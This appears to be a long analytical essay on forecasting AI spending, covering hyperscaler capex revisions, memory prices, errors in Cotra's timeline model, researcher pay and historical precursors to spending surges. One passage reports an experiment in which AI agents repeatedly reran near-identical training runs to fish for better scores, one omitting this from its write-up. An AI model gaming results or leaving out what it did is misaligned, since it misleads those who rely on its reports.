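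The consensus forecast for 2026 was also too low, at $465 billion in October 2025 and $527 billion that December. Analysts expected yearly growth to slow from 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 per cent by the end of 2026. Goldman Sachs thought, judging by earlier technology booms, that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion. By August 2026 the consensus had risen by more than that, to $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

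Many of the upward revisions probably came when companies announced their plans. In January 2026 those four companies expected to spend more than $640 billion that year, counting Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft. This was over $100 billion more than analysts had forecast for all the hyperscalers a few weeks earlier. The four companies' combined plans then rose by only about 14 per cent, to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. By the end of September the four had already spent more than $515 billion.

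TrendForce's forecasts show the revisions in more detail. The later figures come from three TrendForce publications, *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) and a May 2026 update, and from I-Connect007's *Top Eight CSPs' CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026* and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Capex expected in 2026 | Growth from 2025 |
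|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | Over $600 billion | 40% |
| Early 2026 | Over $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | About $830 billion | 79% |
| August 2026 | About $920 billion | 98% |
| October 2026 | $957 billion | 106% |

TrendForce added the Chinese company ByteDance to its original eight companies during this period, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the totals. The nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. At the growth rate TrendForce first expected, they would have spent $575 billion in 2026. Its latest estimate is 66 per cent higher than that.

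Forecasters disagree about how quickly growth will slow in 2027. TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion, 60 per cent more than in 2026. In August the bank Morgan Stanley predicted growth of 30 per cent, to $1.2 trillion worldwide, according to *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. That was $170 billion more than the bank's previous estimate. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies in his forecast are likely to spend a total of $1 trillion, about 37 per cent more than in 2026. Strategists at Goldman Sachs think the consensus for 2027 is probably too low.

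Hyperscaler capex is also an imperfect measure of AI spending. Goldman Sachs points out that it excludes private companies and most foreign ones, and includes some spending unrelated to AI. After adjusting for this, the bank estimates that companies worldwide will invest about $1 trillion in AI in 2026, roughly $200 billion more than the consensus forecast for hyperscaler capex.

### When more dollars do not buy more computing

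AI servers need a lot of memory, and suppliers cannot make enough of it. The research firm TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, the main kind of server memory, to rise by about 270 per cent in 2026, after a rise of 64 per cent in the second half of 2025. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that DRAM prices as a whole would rise by 125 per cent. Higher memory prices increase a cloud company's spending without giving it any more computing.

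Some companies also have to pay earlier. TrendForce raised its forecast of growth in cloud providers' capex in 2027 from 50 to 60 per cent because of advance payments, more expensive servers and component shortages, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). An advance payment can raise capex in one year for equipment that arrives in the next, so it is better evidence of when companies pay than of how many chips they will eventually have.

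The effect of higher prices on the 2026 total is hard to measure. In May TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion to dearer components, or 13 per cent. In August it estimated that memory would take 47 per cent of cloud companies' capex in 2026, which suggests a much larger effect. The table applies each of these estimates to all nine companies:

| Allowance for higher prices | 2026 capex at earlier prices | Growth from 2025 |
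|---|---|---|
| None | $957 billion | 106% |
| 13% of spending, as at Microsoft | $831 billion | 79% |
| Memory is 47% of spending and costs 125% more | $707 billion | 52% |
| Memory is 47% of spending and costs 270% more | $629 billion | 35% |

The last row probably removes too much, because companies bought some of their memory before prices had risen by the full 270 per cent. The 47 per cent share also looks high. Google reported that servers and networking equipment together made up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and memory is only one part of a server.

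Even in the last row, spending is 9 per cent above the $575 billion implied by TrendForce's original forecast, and in the row based on Microsoft it is 45 per cent above. The forecast therefore underestimated how much equipment companies would buy, but by less than the 66 per cent gap in dollars. If TrendForce had already allowed for some price rises in October 2025, it underestimated equipment purchases by more than these figures.

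Prices could matter even more in 2027. In August TrendForce expected capex to grow by another 50 per cent and memory's share of it to reach 68 per cent, which implies that spending on memory would more than double while spending on everything else would fall by about 9 per cent. TrendForce expected the supply of server memory to grow by only 27 per cent, so most of the extra spending on memory would go on higher prices. But in October TrendForce forecast that shipments of AI servers would still grow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a fall in all other spending, so the 68 per cent may be too high.

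These price rises matter for the formula for the wait because it separates spending growth, s, from price-performance growth, p. A forecaster who used the 106 per cent rise in capex for s and left p at 1.4 would expect the computing that cloud companies buy each year to grow 2.9-fold. With capex growth measured at earlier prices, the forecast would be between 1.9-fold and 2.5-fold.

Price-performance counts as technical difficulty under the test used so far, so a forecaster who missed the rise in memory prices made a technical error. But the cloud companies' own orders caused much of the memory shortage, so a forecaster who foresaw the surge in spending would also have had good reason to expect higher memory prices.

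## How much of the error in AI timelines came from spending

Two analyses of how much spending contributed to errors in AI timelines seem to conflict. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, found that spending growth accounted for more of the gap between the superforecasters' dates and Epoch AI's than any other input. But Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in 2026 that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and badly wrong about algorithmic progress.

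### The tournament's forecasts in two models

Hadshar put the 2022 tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach:

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
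| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Spending growth was the largest cause of the differences, with algorithmic progress close behind.

Using the superforecasters' inputs in Bio Anchors delays its median to about 2090. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* names spending growth and the price of computing as the two main causes. The superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra expected it to halve every 2.5 years. They were more optimistic than she was about algorithms, expecting the computation required to halve every 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. However, the tournament's question about algorithms covered only image classification, which may improve faster than AI in general.

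The superforecasters themselves did not believe in either 2065 or 2090. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75 per cent, whereas the Direct Approach gives 53 per cent with their own inputs and Bio Anchors gives about 35 per cent. The exercise measures how sensitive the models are to spending, and most of the superforecasters' doubts must have had other causes.

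### What Cotra got wrong

Alexander compared forecasts with outcomes, using a 2025 review by John Crox that drew on Epoch AI's data. The inputs multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and each input's share of the error is

ln(measured growth / forecast growth) / ln(total measured growth / total forecast growth)

| Yearly multiplier | Cotra | Epoch AI's data | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
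| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Price-performance | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Length of the training run | 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 100% |

Cotra's column matches her published inputs. Spending that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, prices that halve every 2.5 years give a factor of 1.3, and her range for algorithms gives a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

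Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, which does not fit these figures. He probably used the wrong number, since 3.6 is the product of the first three rows of Epoch AI's column, as he says earlier in the post.

Calculating the wait at different growth rates supports this reading. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and the comparison Cotra weighted most heavily requires 3 × 10^34. Growth of 2.4-fold a year closes that gap in about 2051, close to her published median of 2050. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would have closed it in about 2041, and the measured rate of 10.7-fold closes it in 2031.

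The slip makes algorithms look like the source of the whole error. Measured growth is three times 3.6, and the measured rate of algorithmic progress is also three, so Cotra appears to have expected no algorithmic progress and forecast everything else correctly. Growth was actually 4.5 times what she expected, and the other inputs account for nearly half of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

### Longer training runs cost money too

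The figures in the Epoch AI column appear to come from Epoch AI's breakdown of training computation. According to that breakdown, the number of chips in the largest runs grew 1.69-fold a year from 2018, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. The "spending" row therefore measures growth in the number of chips rather than in dollars spent.

Cotra's willingness to spend is the cost of the whole training run, so the length of the run counts as spending. A developer who uses the same chips for six months instead of three pays about twice as much or gives up other uses of the chips. Chips and time together grew about 2.55-fold a year, against Cotra's 1.4-fold, which raises spending's share of the gap from 13 to 40 per cent. The share would be 30 per cent with both chips and time at the low ends of Epoch AI's 80 per cent intervals, and 48 per cent with both at the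 high ends. Crox also counted run length as spending when he updated Davidson's model, entering growth in training costs of 2.5-fold a year.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would need to buy chips faster to keep computing growing at the same rate.

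Cotra's 1.4 is also her growth rate for the years after 2025, while Epoch AI's figures describe earlier years, when she expected faster growth. Going from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020 to the $1 billion she forecast for 2025 would have required spending to grow 2.9-fold a year, slightly more than the measured 2.55. The 40 per cent share therefore assumes that spending will keep growing at its past rate instead of slowing as she expected, and her forecast of a slowdown has hardly been tested.

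### Why both findings can hold

The tournament exercise compares forecasters with one another, while Alexander's compares a forecaster's predictions with what happened. Cotra and the superforecasters both expected much slower algorithmic progress than the threefold rate Epoch AI measured. Because they shared most of that error, it explains little of the difference between their Bio Anchors dates. That difference comes mainly from their sharp disagreement about spending.

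Measuring both against the same data shows how much the answer depends on the forecaster:

| Share of the shortfall in growth | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, including longer runs | 40% | 51% |
| Price-performance | 5% | 10% |
| Algorithmic progress | 55% | 39% |

The superforecasters' median answers imply that effective compute would double each year. Their largest error was about spending, while Cotra's was about algorithmic progress. The share of the superforecasters' error that came from algorithms is less certain, because estimating it means applying a forecast about image classification to AI in general.

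### From growth rates to years

A share of the gap in growth is not a share of the years lost, because spending cannot grow 2.55-fold a year for long. The next table corrects Cotra's inputs separately, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, with and without her cap of about 1 per cent of American output:

| Inputs corrected | Date without a cap | Date with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2051 | 2051 |
| Spending, including longer runs | 2038 | 2048 |
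| Algorithmic progress | 2036 | 2036 |
| All | 2031 | 2031 |

Without a cap on spending, correcting spending changes the forecast almost as much as correcting algorithms. But the 2038 date requires a single training run costing more than $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. With the cap, spending reaches about $300 billion at the end of 2031 and then grows only as fast as the economy, so slow algorithms would delay the goal until 2048.

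Correcting spending therefore moves the forecast only two to four years earlier, whether this is done before or after the other corrections, while correcting algorithms moves it roughly 14 to 17 years earlier. This supports Alexander's view that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast close to current ones. About $150 billion is enough to reach the goal by 2031 if algorithms improve quickly, but even a much larger budget falls short if they improve slowly.

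The table uses Cotra's estimate of the computation required, but Crox used a lower one. Alexander reports that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model brings the date forward to 2030, but Crox had also cut the computation required from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. He did so because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Faster growth in computing and algorithms alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The lower computation requirement alone gives 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028, before he allows for a slowdown. By his own account, only about half of the revision came from faster growth. The rest came from the lower estimate of difficulty, which depends heavily on the 2.5 per cent figure.

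### Does money buy better algorithms?

These calculations treat algorithmic progress as independent of spending. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that in Davidson's model and GATE, this progress depends on research inputs, including the computing used for experiments.

Davidson's model had research inputs growing by about 18 per cent a year, and each doubling of inputs produced 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. To match Epoch AI's figure of threefold progress a year, Crox's update kept the 1.25 but raised input growth to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. On this account, Davidson was right about how much research it takes to improve an algorithm but underestimated how much companies would invest in research.

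Crox chose the figure of 2.4 to produce the answer he needed, so it is not independent evidence, but it is at least plausible. OpenAI's budget for research computing was due to rise 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, enough to buy about 2.5 times as much computing if price-performance improves 1.4-fold. These figures cover one company in one year, and the budget includes training runs as well as experiments.

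Suppose research inputs had grown only about 1.8-fold a year, the rate at which Cotra expected training computation to grow. With Crox's returns, algorithms would have improved 2.1-fold a year. The difference between Cotra's 1.3 and 2.1 would then be a technical error, and the difference between 2.1 and 3.0 would come from bigger research budgets. Counting the second part as investment raises investment's share of the total gap from 40 to 63 per cent. With the lower returns that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, the share is 75 per cent.

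These percentages are closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because Cotra based her low figure mainly on past measurements, not on an assumption of small research budgets. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to match an image classifier called AlexNet halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra lowered that figure because she reasoned that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. If she had used 1.7 unchanged, her date would have been about 2044 instead of 2051. Alexander points out that later research found very different rates for easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

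Her mistake was therefore in how she measured progress, even if money explains much of why progress was fast. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and she gave no forecast of research budgets that could be compared with what companies spent.

### Replies to Alexander

Some readers doubted that one bad input explains the late date. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have largely determined the date in advance, and that if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter noted that her later revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed the change more to thinking and conversation than to events, but did not accuse her of dishonesty.

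If this is right, dividing the error among the inputs is pointless, because nobody chose them independently. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust the algorithmic figure, since she had based it on the only suitable study available, and that her other inputs turned out roughly right. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress, so she must have had some room. Neither could prove the point, but the revision does show that a reasonable version of the same model could give 2040 without correcting the input Alexander blames.

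David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's estimate of the computation required depended on how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the human brain. She put the shortfall at a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's slow rate of 1.3-fold a year, algorithms improve about 190-fold in 20 years.

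An error in the starting point would be technical, and a table of growth rates would not show it. A tenfold error would move the forecast date by 2.7 years at Cotra's growth rates and by about one year at the measured rates.

### The acceleration of 2026

All of these shares use data from before the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss (its models' error in predicting unseen data). That trend alone cannot show whether OpenAI was using more computing or using it better.

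Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) quotes a member of METR, the research group that published the analysis, who thinks that using computing more efficiently, rather than using more of it, is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The best guess in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates is that algorithmic progress is now tenfold a year. If that is right, algorithmic progress would account for 75 per cent of the gap between Cotra's growth rates and the measured ones, and spending would account for 22 per cent.

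Pretraining loss also leaves out part of what developers pay for. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time "reasoning" models such as o3 appeared, though one of its four measures showed no change. Developers were then using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. Both are new methods that also use more computing, and Cotra's model has no separate term for either.

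The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation for the change in 2026 (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity it already had. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks any other explanation should have to be shown to be better. If gw is right, some of the money behind the sudden progress of 2026 was spent well before the loss began to fall faster, so a forecaster who matched each year's progress with that year's spending would credit too much of the progress to algorithms.

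## Spending on AI researchers

A company trying to improve its algorithms pays for computing to run experiments and for people to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Spending on skilled labour can therefore surge too, though a company that doubles its payroll may have far fewer than twice as many researchers.

### Headcount and pay at Anthropic

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from the documents Anthropic filed before it went public in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic's staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year. Staff costs rose faster, reaching $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier.

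Anthropic attributed the extra cost to its larger workforce, but headcount growing at that rate would have raised the bill only 2.7-fold, so the cost of each employee must have roughly doubled. Nearly three-quarters of the increase was pay in shares, which costs more when a company's valuation rises. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter. This is the quarter's total divided by the 5,300 employees at the end of the quarter, so the true average was probably a little higher. These totals cover all Anthropic employees, including sales staff and lawyers, and do not show how much went to researchers.

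Anthropic's spending on computing has risen roughly 4.2-fold a year since 2023, faster than its headcount, and each dollar bought more computation as chips improved. Much of that computing serves customers, so the comparison with staff is loose, but the two kinds of spending clearly respond to money at different speeds. Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes about half of the third-quarter figure to short-term contracts. Staff costs in the third quarter were only 8 per cent above their average for the previous two quarters. For every dollar it spent on staff, Anthropic spent $2.80 on computing in the first half of the year and almost $6 in the third quarter.

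### Why high pay may not add researchers

Meta led the competition to hire AI researchers in 2025. According to Kabir, one of its recruits, whose pay package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left after a year. According to Stanford HAI, Google agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a company that makes AI coding tools, and hired its key staff. The $2.4 billion is about three-quarters of what Anthropic spent on its workforce in the first half of 2026. Also in July 2025, investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab, a new company founded by former OpenAI researchers.

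This money moved people who were already working on AI. Experience with the largest training runs is scarce because only a few companies carry them out, and a newcomer needs years to acquire it. That experience is worth more as computing budgets grow. If a researcher at a company spending $40 billion a year on computing finds a way to do the same work with 1 per cent less, the company saves $400 million a year. Rivals can sensibly bid enormous sums for someone they think might do this, but their bids do not increase the number of such people.

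If 2,000 people have the experience companies want, and a bidding war doubles their pay and attracts 100 more, spending rises by 110 per cent but the number of researchers rises by only 5 per cent. A forecaster who measured labour in dollars would mistake the higher pay for extra research. Similarly, a forecaster who ignored memory prices would overestimate how many servers the cloud companies had bought.

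Moving researchers between firms can still speed up progress. Someone who leaves a company with few chips for one with many can run more experiments, and brings some knowledge of what has already failed. High pay should also attract students and physicists to AI research over several years, but that is too slow for a company that wants results within a year. General Groves had the same problem with physicists for the Manhattan Project in 1943.

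### What doubling the staff achieves

Jones's equation for new ideas has a single term, H, for research effort. In AI that effort has two parts, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. Economists often combine two such inputs in this form:

H = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the number of researchers and E is the computing available for experiments, each measured relative to its starting level. The constant ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root of L × E, and as ρ falls further, the scarcer input increasingly limits the result. The weights of one half are only for illustration.

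Imagine a company whose 1,000 researchers share 50,000 chips. It hires another 1,000 and buys no chips, so each researcher now has 25 instead of 50. The table gives research effort as a multiple of what it was before, with a more extreme case beside it:

| ρ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 50.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 30 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 10 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
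| −4 | 1.17 | 1.19 |

At ρ = 0, doubling the staff raises research effort by 41 per cent. The time this saves depends on how much research improves algorithms. With the returns Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, which already allow for duplicated work, the extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 39 per cent more efficient than they would have been. At the growth rates used earlier (5.2-fold a year for training computation and threefold for algorithms), that brings a goal forward by about six weeks. Doubling the computation in training runs would bring it forward by three months.

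Extra researchers are worth more to a company whose computing has grown faster than its research staff. If ρ is −1 and computing per researcher has quadrupled, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent before the increase in computing. This may be another reason why companies with huge computing budgets pay researchers so much.

The table also shows why economists find ρ so hard to estimate. Doubling the number of researchers gives fairly similar results in most rows, so it is hard to tell from ordinary growth in staff which row is right. The results differ much more with 100 times as many researchers, ranging from 1.19 to 50.5. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, ask how much a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, would speed up AI progress. They argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker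 than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

### AI systems as research labour

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can raise L without any hiring. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that most of the people he met at leading AI companies wrote all their code through AI systems. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for each day its human researchers did. Taken at face value, this quadruples the research workforce. With computing fixed, the formula then gives 2 times the original research effort at ρ = 0 and 1.6 times at ρ = −1.

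An agent's day doesn't equal a researcher's, however, because agents and people do different work. If coding takes half of a researcher's week, an agent that codes instantly can at most double that researcher's output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up by less than those measures suggested. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

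The best evidence of a large effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI systems doing research probably account for most of the acceleration. METR had unusual access to the company, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautions that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

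Tests of whether agents can do research by themselves have gone much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had to invent a way of improving a model after its main training. They had 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the technique.

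Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. It seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up.

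Checking such work takes up some of the human time that agents are supposed to save. Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the published technique in their training data, but they still did not match it, so a shortage of original ideas was not the only problem. The experiment covers only one technique. Owen and Bye think models a year older would have done far worse.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies and argues that most benchmarks overstate agents' abilities because their tasks are narrow and have easily checked answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated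 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These failures do not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. An agent that cannot run a research project alone can still save a lot of time for someone who can, and Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and catch the mistakes. But the failures make it risky to count agents as extra researchers and take the answer from the right-hand column of the table. Epoch AI has begun a more careful count, listing over sixty tasks in AI research and rating from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one.

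Agents also make it harder to distinguish spending on labour from spending on computing. They run on chips, so a company pays for them out of its computing budget, and they may compete with experiments for the same machines. A forecaster who predicted research payrolls perfectly could therefore still underestimate research labour. The error would be technical if the forecaster did not expect AI to become able to do the work, and an investment error if the forecaster expected that but underestimated how many chips companies would give to agents. These errors will be hard to separate at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which would make its investment in research labour depend directly on technical progress.

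### Forecasts of spending on researchers

Dated forecasts of how much companies will spend on AI researchers seem to be scarce. The forecasts from the XPT, Wall Street and TrendForce all concern computing or equipment. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the LEAP panel about hiring and company valuations, which comes closer. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's answers:

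| Question | Recent level | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | Close to 7% until 2040 |
| Valuation per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030 |

Neither answer implies a figure for pay. Valuation per employee can rise because share prices go up or companies employ fewer people, and the hiring question doesn't cover the experienced researchers Meta and its rivals were competing to hire.

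Forecasters may have neglected payrolls because they had little data to check their predictions against. A company's total staff costs do not show how much its researchers earned. Better records are starting to appear. For example, a November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's use of agents with its human labour costs. Forecasters can measure how far capital expenditure in 2025 exceeded expectations, but they cannot do the same for that year's pay offers because they have no earlier predictions to compare them with.

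## Signals that come before a surge

A company's accounts show spending only after it has happened, so forecasters need earlier evidence to anticipate a surge. The earliest evidence is usually the vaguest. A scientific result can come years before the investment without indicating its size. A signed contract specifies the amount but may come only months before the first payment.

The surges described so far came after changes in what sponsors believed or wanted, signs of hidden work, and formal commitments of money:

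| Signal | Case | Lead time | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility result | Frisch and Peierls's calculation, March 1940 | 30 months before major spending | Discovery of fission in Berlin, 1938 |
| Rival's success | Gagarin's flight, April 1961 | Under 3 months before NASA's budget began to rise | Sputnik, which led to much smaller projects |
| Approval by someone who controls the money | Roosevelt's decision, January 1942 | 8 months before major spending | Vice President Agnew's support for Mars |
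| Missing research papers | American work on fission, from about 1940 | About 2 years before major spending | German work on fission |
| Orders and materials | DuPont's order to design a plutonium plant, December 1942 | 18 months before employment peaked | German purchases of heavy water |

These lead times come from projects that governments funded. Nobody keeps a full list of promising results that sponsors ignored, so the table cannot show how often each signal fails.

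### What sponsors believe about their rivals

A feasibility result gives a long warning but does not show which country will act on it. German chemists discovered fission, yet according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the Nazi government was in no hurry to use it. Heisenberg later complained that Germany had shown little interest in atomic physics before the war, apparently meaning that it had provided little money.

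American scientists expected much more from Germany. In a 1940 letter reproduced in *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012), Einstein warned again about German uranium research. He had already told Roosevelt that the son of a German under-secretary of state was working with uranium chemists at a leading institute. Manhattan Project scientists admitted in the Franck Report of June 1945 that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the war in Europe ended. According to a passage quoted by Grimm Gallery, the German work was the main reason American scientists had pushed for such a large programme.

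To predict what a sponsor will do, a forecaster needs to know what the sponsor believes about its rivals, even if that belief is wrong, as the American fear of a German atomic bomb was.

ChatGPT was released just before the 2023 jump in AI chip sales, but private investment in AI companies was lower that year than in 2021. Its release was therefore an early signal of chip purchases, but was misleading about investment in AI companies for at least a year.

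### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron hitting them. In 1942 Flyorov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, searched foreign journals for recent work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Western Allies must both be working on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet programme.

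The silence was a signal because physicists normally published their results. Physics Today (1976) describes how even scientists who worried about the consequences of their discoveries resisted Szilard's pre-war calls for secrecy. American physicists had also not responded to Flyorov and Petrzhak's discovery. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project, thought this lack of response helped to convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb, according to a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books.

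But missing papers show only that scientists or officials think a subject is sensitive. When the silence began, in about 1940, the American government had provided just $6,000 for uranium research. German scientists had also stopped publishing and were working on fission, but their government never paid for a production programme. Flyorov could not have told from the journals which country was about to spend $2 billion.

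His letter did not immediately produce a Soviet surge, either. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both Soviet scientists and spies, according to an archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. The all-out effort came after Hiroshima, about three years after Flyorov wrote.

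By then journalists were hearing rumours of the Soviet bomb project. Time reported that Stalin had told the physicist Peter Kapitza to "build whatever you need" and had ordered Lazar Kaganovich, the head of heavy industry, to produce a bomb in two years. The rumours were right about the urgency but wrong about who was in charge. Stalin had given the main responsibility to his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria. The article also repeated a claim that Russia had rays that could explode any atomic bomb from 12 miles away.

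Scientists leaving their universities can be just as hard to interpret. A spy who found empty American physics departments in 1943 could not have known whether the staff were working on radar or a bomb. Researchers' moves between AI companies are easier to follow, but often mean only that rivals are bidding for the same people. AI companies keep many of their methods secret in ordinary times, so a lack of papers is weaker evidence of a coming surge than it was in 1942.

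### The spending plans of February 2026

Companies' own plans, which they call guidance, give a forecaster an amount and a year. In February 2026 Alphabet and Amazon announced far more capital spending than analysts had predicted:

| Company | Consensus for 2026, from Bloomberg | Consensus for 2026, from LSEG | Company's plan | Plan above consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $119.5 billion | $115.3 billion | $175 billion to $185 billion | 51–56% |
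| Amazon | About $150 billion | $144.7 billion | About $200 billion | 33–38% |

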